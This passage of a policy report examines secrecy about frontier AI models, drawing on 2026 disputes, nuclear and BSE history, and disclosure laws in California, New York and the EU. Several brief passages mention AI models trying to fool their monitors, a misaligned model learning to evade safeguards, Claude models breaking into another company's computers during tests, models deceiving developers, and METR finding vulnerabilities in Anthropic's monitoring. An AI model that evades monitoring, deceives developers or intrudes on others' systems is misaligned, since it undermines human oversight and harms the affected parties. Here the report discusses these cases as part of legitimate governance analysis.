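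Almost everyone who commented on these decisions works on AI, writes about it or campaigns on technology policy. Robert Scoble, a technology blogger quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, said he had never seen "the AI community so angry" at a major release. He may be right, but members of that community were also the people most likely to encounter Fable 5's limit, since most Claude users have never asked for help training a frontier model. The groups that wrote to the president are not a representative sample of the public either, since several exist to campaign for open government.

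When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, more than half did not know enough about the dispute to say. The protest that filled AI researchers' social media for two days evidently did not reach most voters. Polls before and after the three disputes found that almost the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too quickly, but people could have lost trust in Anthropic or the White House without changing that answer.

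None of the cases isolates the effect of secrecy, which would have been hard to measure even with a well-timed poll. In April, most people who heard that Anthropic was withholding a model also heard that the model had found flaws in every major operating system, which is alarming however openly a company announces it. People's views of the White House framework depended partly on their views of President Trump, and there was no published version to compare with the secret one.

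The Fable 5 case comes closest, because Anthropic removed the concealment within days but kept a limit on the same kind of research. People who objected on 9 June and were satisfied on 11 June were presumably angry mainly about the concealment, although Anthropic also apologised in those two days and showed that it would respond to criticism. Nobody asked the same people for their opinion before and after, so if the anger faded, the apology could explain it just as well as the new notice could.

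## What secrecy did to public acceptance of nuclear technology and British beef

The disputes of 2026 are too recent to show whether secrecy about AI will do lasting damage, but the effects of secrecy in two older cases can be traced over decades. The US government hid the building of the atomic bomb and later withheld bad news about nuclear power. The British government spent years reassuring people about a cattle disease that turned out to kill humans.

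### The Manhattan Project and Congress

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress had to approve the spending, but the project's leaders did not want to tell most members what it was for. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders hid the funds in larger spending bills and told colleagues that these items were part of the war effort and should not be questioned.

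The secrecy was incomplete. In a memo on how the project was funded and who knew about it, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote that he and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had testified about it off the record (Patterson, 1945). He added that a House subcommittee had heard of it "in a general way", as the reason why some of the army's requests were so large. Members had also heard a good deal from their constituents, which is not surprising given that the plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee alone had about 75,000 workers.

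Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview about the project's funding, reports that only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the project was making. It describes the secret passage of $800 million as "entirely a leadership-driven exploit". Kokotajlo's remark that the project was secret from Congress is therefore true of nearly all its members, but not of its leaders.

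Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the plants. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him it was secret, and Truman dropped the matter. Truman later became vice-president, but Stimson explained the bomb to him only after President Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before Truman's government used it.

When the Manhattan Project became public in August 1945, Americans did not seem to mind the secrecy. In a Gallup poll that month, 85% approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. The question was about the bomb rather than the secrecy, and a long war was ending. Still, the result counts against the claim that people always react angrily when they discover a secret. Americans could see why their government had hidden the project from its enemies, and they thought it had worked.

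Atomic Archive calls the Manhattan Project's secrecy "a blessing in disguise". The project's managers could quickly put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes without defending each choice in public. An AI company might say the same about its research. But much of the nuclear secrecy continued after the wartime reason for it ended in 1945.

### Oppenheimer and Operation Candor

After World War II, Congress gave control of nuclear technology to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In November 1952, a few days before Dwight Eisenhower won the presidential election, the United States tested a hydrogen device on a Pacific island. The test destroyed the island and left an underwater crater 1,500 yards across, according to the Eisenhower Presidential Library's *Atoms for Peace*. The explosion was hundreds of times larger than the one at Hiroshima, but Americans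 voted without knowing about it. The AEC's public statement came after the election and said only that the tests had included research on thermonuclear weapons.

Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, argued in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953) that officials should tell the public roughly how large the American and Soviet arsenals were and how fast they were growing. He could not publish the figures himself, so he wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would do little to offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. This illustration helped voters understand what the arms race meant for a policy of staying ahead, without helping anyone build a weapon. Oppenheimer also thought secrecy led to foolish decisions, because the few officials who knew the facts had hardly anyone to discuss them with.

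The Eisenhower administration was already planning something similar. *Operation Candor*, a press article from August 1953, describes a series of speeches by the president, his cabinet and others about defence, foreign policy, atomic weapons and taxes. According to the article, Eisenhower was convinced before he took office that Americans "often opposed necessary programs because they did not fully understand" them. In *Oppenheimer's Style and Candor II*, the blogger johnw reads Oppenheimer's essay as a set of requirements for this campaign.

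Oppenheimer wanted candour so that more people could judge the government's policy, and some of them might have rejected it. Eisenhower wanted it because he expected that people who knew more would support him. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Newspaper Article on President Eisenhower’s Proposed “Operation Candor”* summarises journalist Stewart Alsop's column from that September about a campaign to educate Americans about the growing Soviet nuclear threat. A government that chooses facts to win support for defence spending may leave out those that would weaken its case.

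The campaign never ran as planned. Drafts of the speech on nuclear weapons were so bleak that Eisenhower wanted to add something hopeful. In a 1955 letter summarised by the Eisenhower Foundation, his former adviser C. D. Jackson credited him with the idea of an international pool of atomic material for peaceful uses. Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. He disclosed some facts, including that the United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests and that its hydrogen weapons had the force of millions of tons of TNT, but he presented them alongside promises of better medicine and plentiful electricity.

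No one can tell from this episode whether the bleaker speech would have caused panic, because nobody gave it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the AEC was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. A history of the period hosted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the AEC's successors, examines how well the agency did at "promoting nuclear power, governing nuclear safety, and maintaining public confidence". These goals conflicted whenever the news about safety was bad.

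In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. Several years later its experts repeated the estimate for the much larger reactors that companies were planning, and found that the worst case could kill up to 45,000. Officials considered such an accident extremely unlikely and worried that the public would misunderstand the figures, so they did not publish them. The working papers came out in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

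By then the AEC was also holding public hearings on whether the emergency cooling systems in reactors would work. The hearings ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973. Engineers from the agency's own laboratories testified that they had doubts, and people who had believed the AEC's reassurances learned that some of its experts were less confident.

On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC's work between two new agencies, one for regulation and one for research. Distrust was only one of the reasons. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government wanted a single body to research every source of energy. Many critics also objected to the AEC's double role, which would have been a conflict of interest even if the agency had published everything.

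Some senators still felt poorly informed about nuclear matters. In July 1974 Stuart Symington introduced a bill to ensure that the Senate got the nuclear information it needed for its decisions. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) recommended that President Ford approve the final version, which required members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to report to both houses every year. Almost thirty years after the Manhattan Project, most of Congress relied on a small group of colleagues for this information and needed a law to get regular reports from them.

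It is hard to tell how much trust the AEC lost by withholding safety information, because pollsters asked about nuclear power much more often than about the agency, and because trust in the whole federal government was falling sharply at the same time. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, the share of Americans who trusted Washington to do what is right most of the time or always fell from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974. The AEC would probably have lost trust in those years whatever it published. However, the fall is usually attributed to Vietnam and Watergate, which were partly scandals about official deception, so concealment could still have been a cause.

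Fallout from weapons tests explains the AEC's troubles better than reactor accidents do, since no reactor accident had caused known harm to the American public by 1974. In the 1950s the agency repeatedly told people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in no danger, and many later blamed the tests for their cancers. The harm and the false reassurance came together, so their effects on trust are almost impossible to separate.

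In the mid-1970s, after the safety disputes, polls still found more Americans in favour of building nuclear power plants than against. Support fell sharply after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, so the accident seems to have done more than the secrecy to turn people against the technology. The earlier secrecy may have added to the loss of support by giving people a reason to doubt officials who said that little radiation had escaped, but the polls do not show whether it did.

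### What British officials said about BSE

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. During the first half of 1987 the State Veterinary Service stopped its staff from making the disease public, which slowed the collection of data on how far it had spread.

Ministers heard about BSE on 5 June 1987, according to The Herald's *Officials feared public alarm about BSE*. Soon afterwards, an agriculture ministry official warned a junior minister in a memo that other countries might take fright and ban imports of British cattle, semen and embryos. Officials thought it best to acknowledge the disease and stress that they were investigating it thoroughly. Until they knew more, they recommended only trying to keep publicity "well-informed and not unduly alarmist".

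This approach was reasonable at first, because scientists thought BSE would behave like scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for centuries without any sign of harm to people. As a precaution, the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food in 1989. But the comparison with scrapie looked weaker over time, for example when a pet cat died of a similar disease in 1990. That May the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

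On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal human brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. Within a week the European Union had banned British beef exports worldwide. Officials had feared such a ban in 1987, though more openness then might only have brought it forward by nine years.

### The Phillips Inquiry

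The official inquiry into the crisis, led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000, when over 80 people were dead or thought to be dying. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that the government did not lie and that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. It finds that ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. Their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

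The government did not conceal the growing scientific evidence against the scrapie theory, but the BSE Inquiry found that nobody told the public this evidence had made human infection seem more likely. Officials also said repeatedly that beef was safe to eat. Some of these statements did not mention that safety depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous organs properly. People who heard them concluded that BSE could not infect humans at all, and the inquiry called this impression "a significant factor" in the feeling of betrayal.

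An AI developer could publish every test score and still make the same mistake by keeping quiet about its own growing doubts. British consumers did not get the kind of statement about beef that Anthropic made in August 2026, when it admitted that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2.

The reassurance also made the precautions less effective, a harm of secrecy that does not depend on public opinion. The government had not told the people responsible for carrying out the precautions that BSE might threaten human life, and the BSE Inquiry found that the widespread belief that BSE posed no such threat made enforcement less rigorous. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule is a formality will probably not take much care to remove the last piece of spinal cord.

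The inquiry's conclusion about betrayal is a careful judgment rather than a measurement. People had died and almost everyone in Britain had eaten beef, so the public would have been afraid and angry in 1996 even if ministers had spent ten years explaining the uncertainty.

Germany is a partial test of whether such a reaction requires deaths. German ministers had presented their country's beef as free of BSE. When tests found the first home-grown case in November 2000, beef sales fell by about half and the ministers of health and agriculture resigned within two months, although no German had caught the human form of the disease. But Germans had watched Britons die of it, and fear of the disease, rather than the false reassurance, could explain most of the fall in sales.

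In Britain, beef sales recovered faster than the government's reputation. Sales dropped by roughly 40% immediately after the announcement and regained much of the loss over the next few years. Shoppers may have come back because they trusted the strict new controls, liked the lower prices or missed beef, even if they had not forgiven the ministers who had misled them.

### The Food Standards Agency

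In April 2000 Britain moved responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry to a new Food Standards Agency. Its first chairman, John Krebs, welcomed the inquiry's report that October. In a statement carried by Just Food, he said "secrecy, and the reluctance to trust the public" had hampered efforts against BSE, and promised that the agency would never withhold vital information about food risks.

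The Food Standards Agency's board has discussed and decided food policy in public from the start. Krebs (2005), looking back on the agency's first five years, reported that 50 to 100 people usually attended these meetings and that another 1,800 watched his last one online. He contrasted this with an older approach he called "decide, announce and defend". For instance, the agency told the public that scientists could not rule out BSE in sheep. The board still lets anyone who registers watch its meetings, and it publishes its agendas, papers and decisions (Food Standards Agency, *FSA Board Meetings*, 2026).

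Krebs thought that openness was helping to rebuild confidence, and he had some evidence:

- A Norwegian study in 2003 found that public confidence in food safety was higher in Britain than in the five other European countries it covered.
- The agency's annual surveys found that trust in the agency had risen.
- An independent review received comments from 125 organisations and individuals, and most thought the agency had kept its promises.

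Krebs was assessing his own agency, though he admitted that trust is very difficult to measure. A bigger problem is the lack of a comparable figure from before the crisis. The Food Standards Agency's *Background Quality Report for Biannual Public Attitudes Tracker Survey* dates the agency's regular survey to 2001, five years after the announcement. The survey can show whether trust rose after that, but not whether it returned to its level before the crisis.

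Open meetings were only one of several changes that could have produced the rise in trust. The new agency did not have to promote farming, so people had less reason to suspect its motives. Deaths from vCJD also declined after peaking in 2000, which would have calmed people whatever the agency did. The agency's record is encouraging for advocates of openness, but it does not establish that openness caused the rise.

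### How AI differs

Governments held most of the important secrets in both histories, and the public had ways to uncover them. Critics used the Freedom of Information Act against the AEC, and Lord Phillips's inquiry could read the agriculture ministry's internal memos. The public has no general right to see an AI company's papers. But a company may give way to protest sooner, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, whereas the AEC withheld its accident estimates for about eight years. Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. British farmers with healthy herds lost sales in 1996, and a candid AI developer could similarly suffer for what a competitor hid.

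AI also changes much faster. Nearly ten years passed between the discovery of BSE and the announcement that it had probably infected people, whereas an AI company may release a model, or see a rival match it, within months. Officials and executives therefore have less time to build up a record of false reassurance, but also less time to repair the damage. Britain took four years after the 1996 announcement to open the Food Standards Agency, about as long as the period from the launch of ChatGPT to the end of 2026.

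AI is more like beef than nuclear technology in that many people have direct experience of it. About half of Americans now use chatbots, while most in 1953 had never used anything nuclear. British people had eaten beef all their lives and mostly went back to it. But everyday experience did not help them judge the danger, because infected beef tasted the same as any other. Similarly, people can't judge the models a developer has not released by getting good recipes from its chatbot. Shoppers worried about beef could buy chicken instead, but a clerk whose employer requires her to use AI has no such choice.

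## What developers could disclose, what the law requires and what it costs

The US Atomic Energy Commission could have published its accident estimates without helping anyone build a bomb. AI developers could likewise publish much of what voters would want to know about unreleased models, because a plain statement of what a model can do gives an attacker little help. It is harder to decide whether to publish the details that would let outsiders check the statement, since some of them would also help criminals or rival developers. Rules in California, New York and the European Union make developers disclose a good deal, but if a company never releases a model, officials get most of the information and the public gets very little.

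### Four categories of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues drew up questions that developers should answer about the models they use for AI research and other privileged work. They sorted the questions into four categories and considered the possible benefits and harms of answering them, and how a developer could limit the harms.

| Category | Example questions | Benefit | Risk | Suggested safeguard |
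|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model differ from public ones? What share of the company's computing power does it use? | Outsiders can judge the danger and the pace of progress | Rivals learn of a new model early and may speed up | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish only rough figures for computing |
| Usage | Which tasks does the model do? How long does it work without a person steering it? | Outsiders can judge how much damage a failure could do | Rivals learn how the company works; heavy reliance on AI attracts criticism | Publish a general summary and give the details to trusted third parties |
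| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor the model? Has it tried to fool its own monitors? | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards | Publish a redacted account and send the details through secure channels |
| Governance | Who may use the model, and for what? How does the company respond to incidents? | Outsiders can see whether anyone controls the people in charge | The company looks bad, or stops examining itself closely | Publish a summary and let reviewers keep unflattering details confidential |

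Some of these disclosures seem unlikely to burden companies much, because companies have already made similar ones. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview while withholding the model, and revealed that the model had made staff about four times as productive on average. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Competitors may have learned something from these statements, but both companies evidently considered that acceptable.

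Safety mitigations are harder to disclose. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, and safeguards that catch particular violations. A precise description of a monitor might help an attacker get past it, whereas a description of the training rarely helps an attacker. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. His findings are better evidence for the scrutiny argument than most, because he was testing systems that the public never sees. Such access has to be selective, since anyone who could repeat his work could use the vulnerabilities.

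The risk to a company's reputation differs from the other risks because the public has good reason to want information kept from attackers, but no reason to protect a careless developer from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews partly because companies are more open with reviewers who will not publish what they find. They also warn that a company that must publish its findings may avoid looking for problems. Both points are fair, but confidentiality would hide from the public some of the best evidence of whether a developer is trustworthy.

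For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions that they think offer a large benefit at little risk:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- Broadly, how do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety mitigations apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of the changes to its systems for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

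The question about capabilities matters most for democratic consent, and a company could answer it in a paragraph. Anthropic's statement that Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" is a partial answer, because it leaves out which tasks Model 2 was better at.

Charnock and colleagues want a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. Developers now put most such information in system cards, which accompany a release and so can leave out a model the company never releases. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate what the reports would cost. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models, because later it can reuse tests and reports it already produces.

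They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check the answers. After they submitted their paper, METR provided a partial remedy by publishing a joint assessment of the risks from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR examine their strongest internal models, but they took part voluntarily, and any of them could refuse next time.

### Kokotajlo's proposals

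Kokotajlo would go considerably further. In his essay for the AI Futures Project he proposed that:

- company leaders publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, even if it turns out to be possible;
- once a company's models reach an agreed score on certain tests, it publishes its best internal results on every capability of interest;
- at least ten thousand outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model the company still uses internally, so that they can look for flaws and study alignment;
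- the company publishes a safety case (a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough), keeps it up to date and invites comments, and lets employees criticise it online without asking permission.

Publishing scores would be the easiest of these to carry out, and voters would learn roughly how far ahead the secret models are. But scores become less informative as models improve. Anthropic has said that its most concrete tests no longer register increases in capability, and Charnock and colleagues note that two of the tests they recommend may be nearing the same point. A large gap in capability could then appear as 97% for the best public model and 98% for the best internal one. A company could also avoid reaching the agreed score by not running the test, unless the rules required testing on a fixed schedule.

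Giving ten thousand researchers access would allow the most scrutiny and carry the most risk. The researchers would not get the weights, but some might work for a foreign government or a competitor, and monitoring would not always expose them. A request to find flaws in hospital software looks much the same whether the person asking wants to fix them or exploit them. A developer could reduce the risk by giving most researchers a filtered version of the model and letting a smaller, vetted group use the unfiltered one. This arrangement would still allow far more scrutiny than a few dozen employees can provide.

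A public safety case would have to explain why a particular model is safe, which a general risk policy does not. Most people would never read it, but journalists, academics and campaign groups could look for weak steps in its argument. The company would probably have to redact the parts about its monitors. If employees who know what the redacted parts contain could comment freely, they could tell readers whether those parts support the conclusion.

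### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of it and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law exempts companies that only use or build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

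| | What the public gets | What only officials get | Models that stay inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework describing how the developer manages catastrophic risk; a report on each model when the developer deploys it | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The framework, summaries and incident reports cover them; the public reports on individual models do not |
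| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a list of large developers | The same summaries; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same, if the developer builds, deploys or runs the model at least partly in New York |
| EU Code of Practice | Shortened versions of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework; a detailed report on each model by the time it reaches the market; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The framework and incident reports cover them; the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market |

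The California Legislature gave public trust as one reason for SB 53. It wrote in the bill's findings that trust would benefit significantly from greater awareness of frontier capabilities. It cited no evidence for the claim, and the survey experiments give it only mixed support.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with basic facts about a model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law does not require a general account of what the model can do, so a developer could comply without mentioning that its model can do most of an accountant's job. The law gives voters some information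 about disasters but almost none about jobs, although job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey.

Both states consider a model deployed once the developer lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. On that wording, a developer that shares a model with selected companies for their own security work, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, must publish a report even if it never sells the model to the public. A model that only the developer's staff use does not require one. The report is due by the time of deployment, so if a model is above the threshold, releasing it before publishing its safety results, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now probably be illegal.

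Developers may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. This partly meets the standard of second-order publicity, because a public law lists the permitted reasons. But neither state requires developers to send the original to officials, so nobody routinely checks whether a redaction was justified.

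The quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records laws. From 2027, California will publish a yearly overview of incidents that does not identify the companies. The definition of an incident is also narrow. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, as Claude models did in 2026, the developer would probably not have to report it unless someone was hurt, the damage was enormous, or the model had deceived the developer in a way that pointed to a much greater danger.

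New York's law gives its regulator somewhat more control than California's does. Developers in New York need the regulator's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule, whereas those in California can choose another reasonable schedule themselves. New York's regulator can also add publication requirements by regulation, perhaps including one that developers tell the public about internal models, without a new law.

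### The European Code

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models that could cause serious, large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice, gives companies a voluntary way to comply. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

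The Code gives officials much more detail than the American laws do. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, receives each framework and model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A model report has to include all the relevant test results, a description of how the company ran the tests, and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety argument would no longer hold. British ministers left out conditions of this kind when they said that beef was safe.

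Officials also get some warning about models that do not yet exist. A framework includes estimates of when the company will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has now, and a model report describes how the company's more advanced models may differ from current ones. The public versions are summaries, and companies can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

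For models on the market, the Code comes fairly close to Kokotajlo's proposal for outside access. Companies must normally give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards. They usually cannot delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. However, evaluators have no such right of access to a model that a company keeps for itself.

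Whether the AI Act covers purely internal models is a matter of interpretation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that it usually does when a company puts a system into service in the EU for its own use. They still expect officials to learn about such systems mainly from the general framework. The AI Office may have no authority over a model used only in a company's California offices until the company sells it in Europe.

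### Gaps in the rules for internal models

Kwon and Casper compared these three sets of rules with a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found problems with their scope, timing and access to information. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills to regulate frontier AI.

The state laws require a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The main problem of scope is that neither law defines extensive use. An engineer may try a model on a few tasks, colleagues may do the same, and within months the whole company may depend on it without anyone having made a formal decision.

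Disclosures can quickly go out of date because developers can change internal models constantly. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to report. Quarterly summaries limit how long such changes can go unreported, but officials cannot learn from them what the system can do today.

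Access to information is the most serious problem for the public, which relies on officials for it, who in turn rely on the company. The state laws require summaries rather than test data, and give officials no independent way to check the summaries. New York officials will know which companies are large frontier developers but not which models they use internally. The federal bill would let officials demand code and weights, but only from companies they already knew to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

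Developers have some reason to tell the truth. Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only a weak incentive to mislead, because they must publish frameworks that regulators can use against them if the claims turn out to be wrong. But the fines are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company may worry more about an employee exposing the lie. SB 53 protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not when they go to a newspaper. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

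Confidential reports are also useless unless someone competent reads them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter wanted the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and they worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. New York will make large developers pay its office's running costs, which spares taxpayers but does not guarantee that the office can hire people who understand the reports.

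### What the companies say and do

Anthropic and OpenAI both support mandatory disclosure, mainly about models they release. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a framework for managing severe risks and a system card for each model at deployment, with reasonable redactions. It also proposed that the law forbid companies from lying about whether they follow their frameworks. California's SB 53, signed less than three months later, has much the same structure. Anthropic's proposal would prevent companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful, but it would not require them to tell the public about models they never deploy.

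OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further. It calls for yearly independent audits and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and developers would publish its findings and their response. OpenAI also wants certified outsiders to assess "highly capable internal deployments" and progress towards AI that improves itself. CAISI would use those findings to advise policymakers.

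OpenAI argues that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should set the pace of AI development. Its plan would give elected officials better information to set that pace, but voters would have little independent information to judge the officials' decisions about internal models. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for reports of incidents involving "deployed models", which Congress could read as excluding models that only the developer uses. In that case, officials might hear about fewer incidents than under SB 53.

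The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores AI companies out of 100 for what they publish about their flagship models. The average was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though the fall may exaggerate the change because the researchers had added new questions and new companies. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release.

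The index was not designed to measure secrecy about unreleased models, so a company could get a perfect score while hiding a model much stronger than the one it sells. Anthropic has disclosed more about unreleased models than its own proposal would require, since it told the public about Model 2 without planning to release it. But a company that discloses voluntarily can stop when the news becomes awkward.

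### Sorting the facts about one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds serious flaws in common software better than almost any human expert. Its staff use the model to check the company's own code, and it has no plans to let outsiders use it. The developer could divide what it knows as follows:

| Information | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists and staff are using it | Public | Voters cannot ask about a model they have never heard of, and an attacker cannot do much with the fact |
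| It can find serious flaws in most major browsers and operating systems | Public | Software companies need time to prepare, and criminals without the model gain little |
| How often it succeeded, how many of its reports were false alarms, and the test conditions | Public | Without these figures, readers cannot tell a real advance from an advertisement |
| Which programs have flaws that nobody has fixed | Officials only, along with the programs' maintainers | The names would tell attackers where to look |
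| How the company monitors the model, and where the monitoring has failed | Officials only | Officials need to judge whether the safeguards work, but the details would help someone evade them |
| What share of the company's computing power the model uses | Officials only | The figure shows how much the company relies on the model, but could push rivals to race |
| Working code that exploits an unfixed flaw | Secret, except from the program's maintainers | Anyone who has the code can use it, including a spy agency that would rather exploit the flaw than see it fixed |
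| The training method that made the model so good at this | Secret | Rivals and hostile states could copy it, and officials can judge the danger by testing the model |

Developers would probably object most to revealing that the model exists, because rivals would learn that such a capability is possible. The objection is weak in this example because Anthropic publicly revealed this when it announced Mythos Preview. It would be stronger for a capability that no company had yet shown. The developer might then reasonably tell officials at once and the public a few weeks later, provided a published rule limited the delay.

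Developers should share some of the information more widely over time. Once the maintainers have repaired a program, the developer can name it and describe the flaw. Until then, the developer can publish a hash of each report, as Anthropic did. If the model had instead found a weakness in widely used cryptography, the developer might have to keep the details confidential for years.

The officials would also need a way to check what the developer told them. An auditor could examine the test records and the monitoring, but only an audit at one of the two highest assurance levels could reliably establish that the developer had no undisclosed stronger model. If the government kept its own rules for handling the information secret, as the White House did with its testing framework, the public would have little reason to be reassured by the arrangement.

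A developer that did only what SB 53 requires would publish its general framework for managing catastrophic risk but none of the eight items in the table. It would send California's Office of Emergency Services a periodic summary of the risks from internal use, which might not reveal how good the model was at finding flaws. It would have to publish a report on the model only if it let outsiders use the model, and it could leave the false alarms out of that report.
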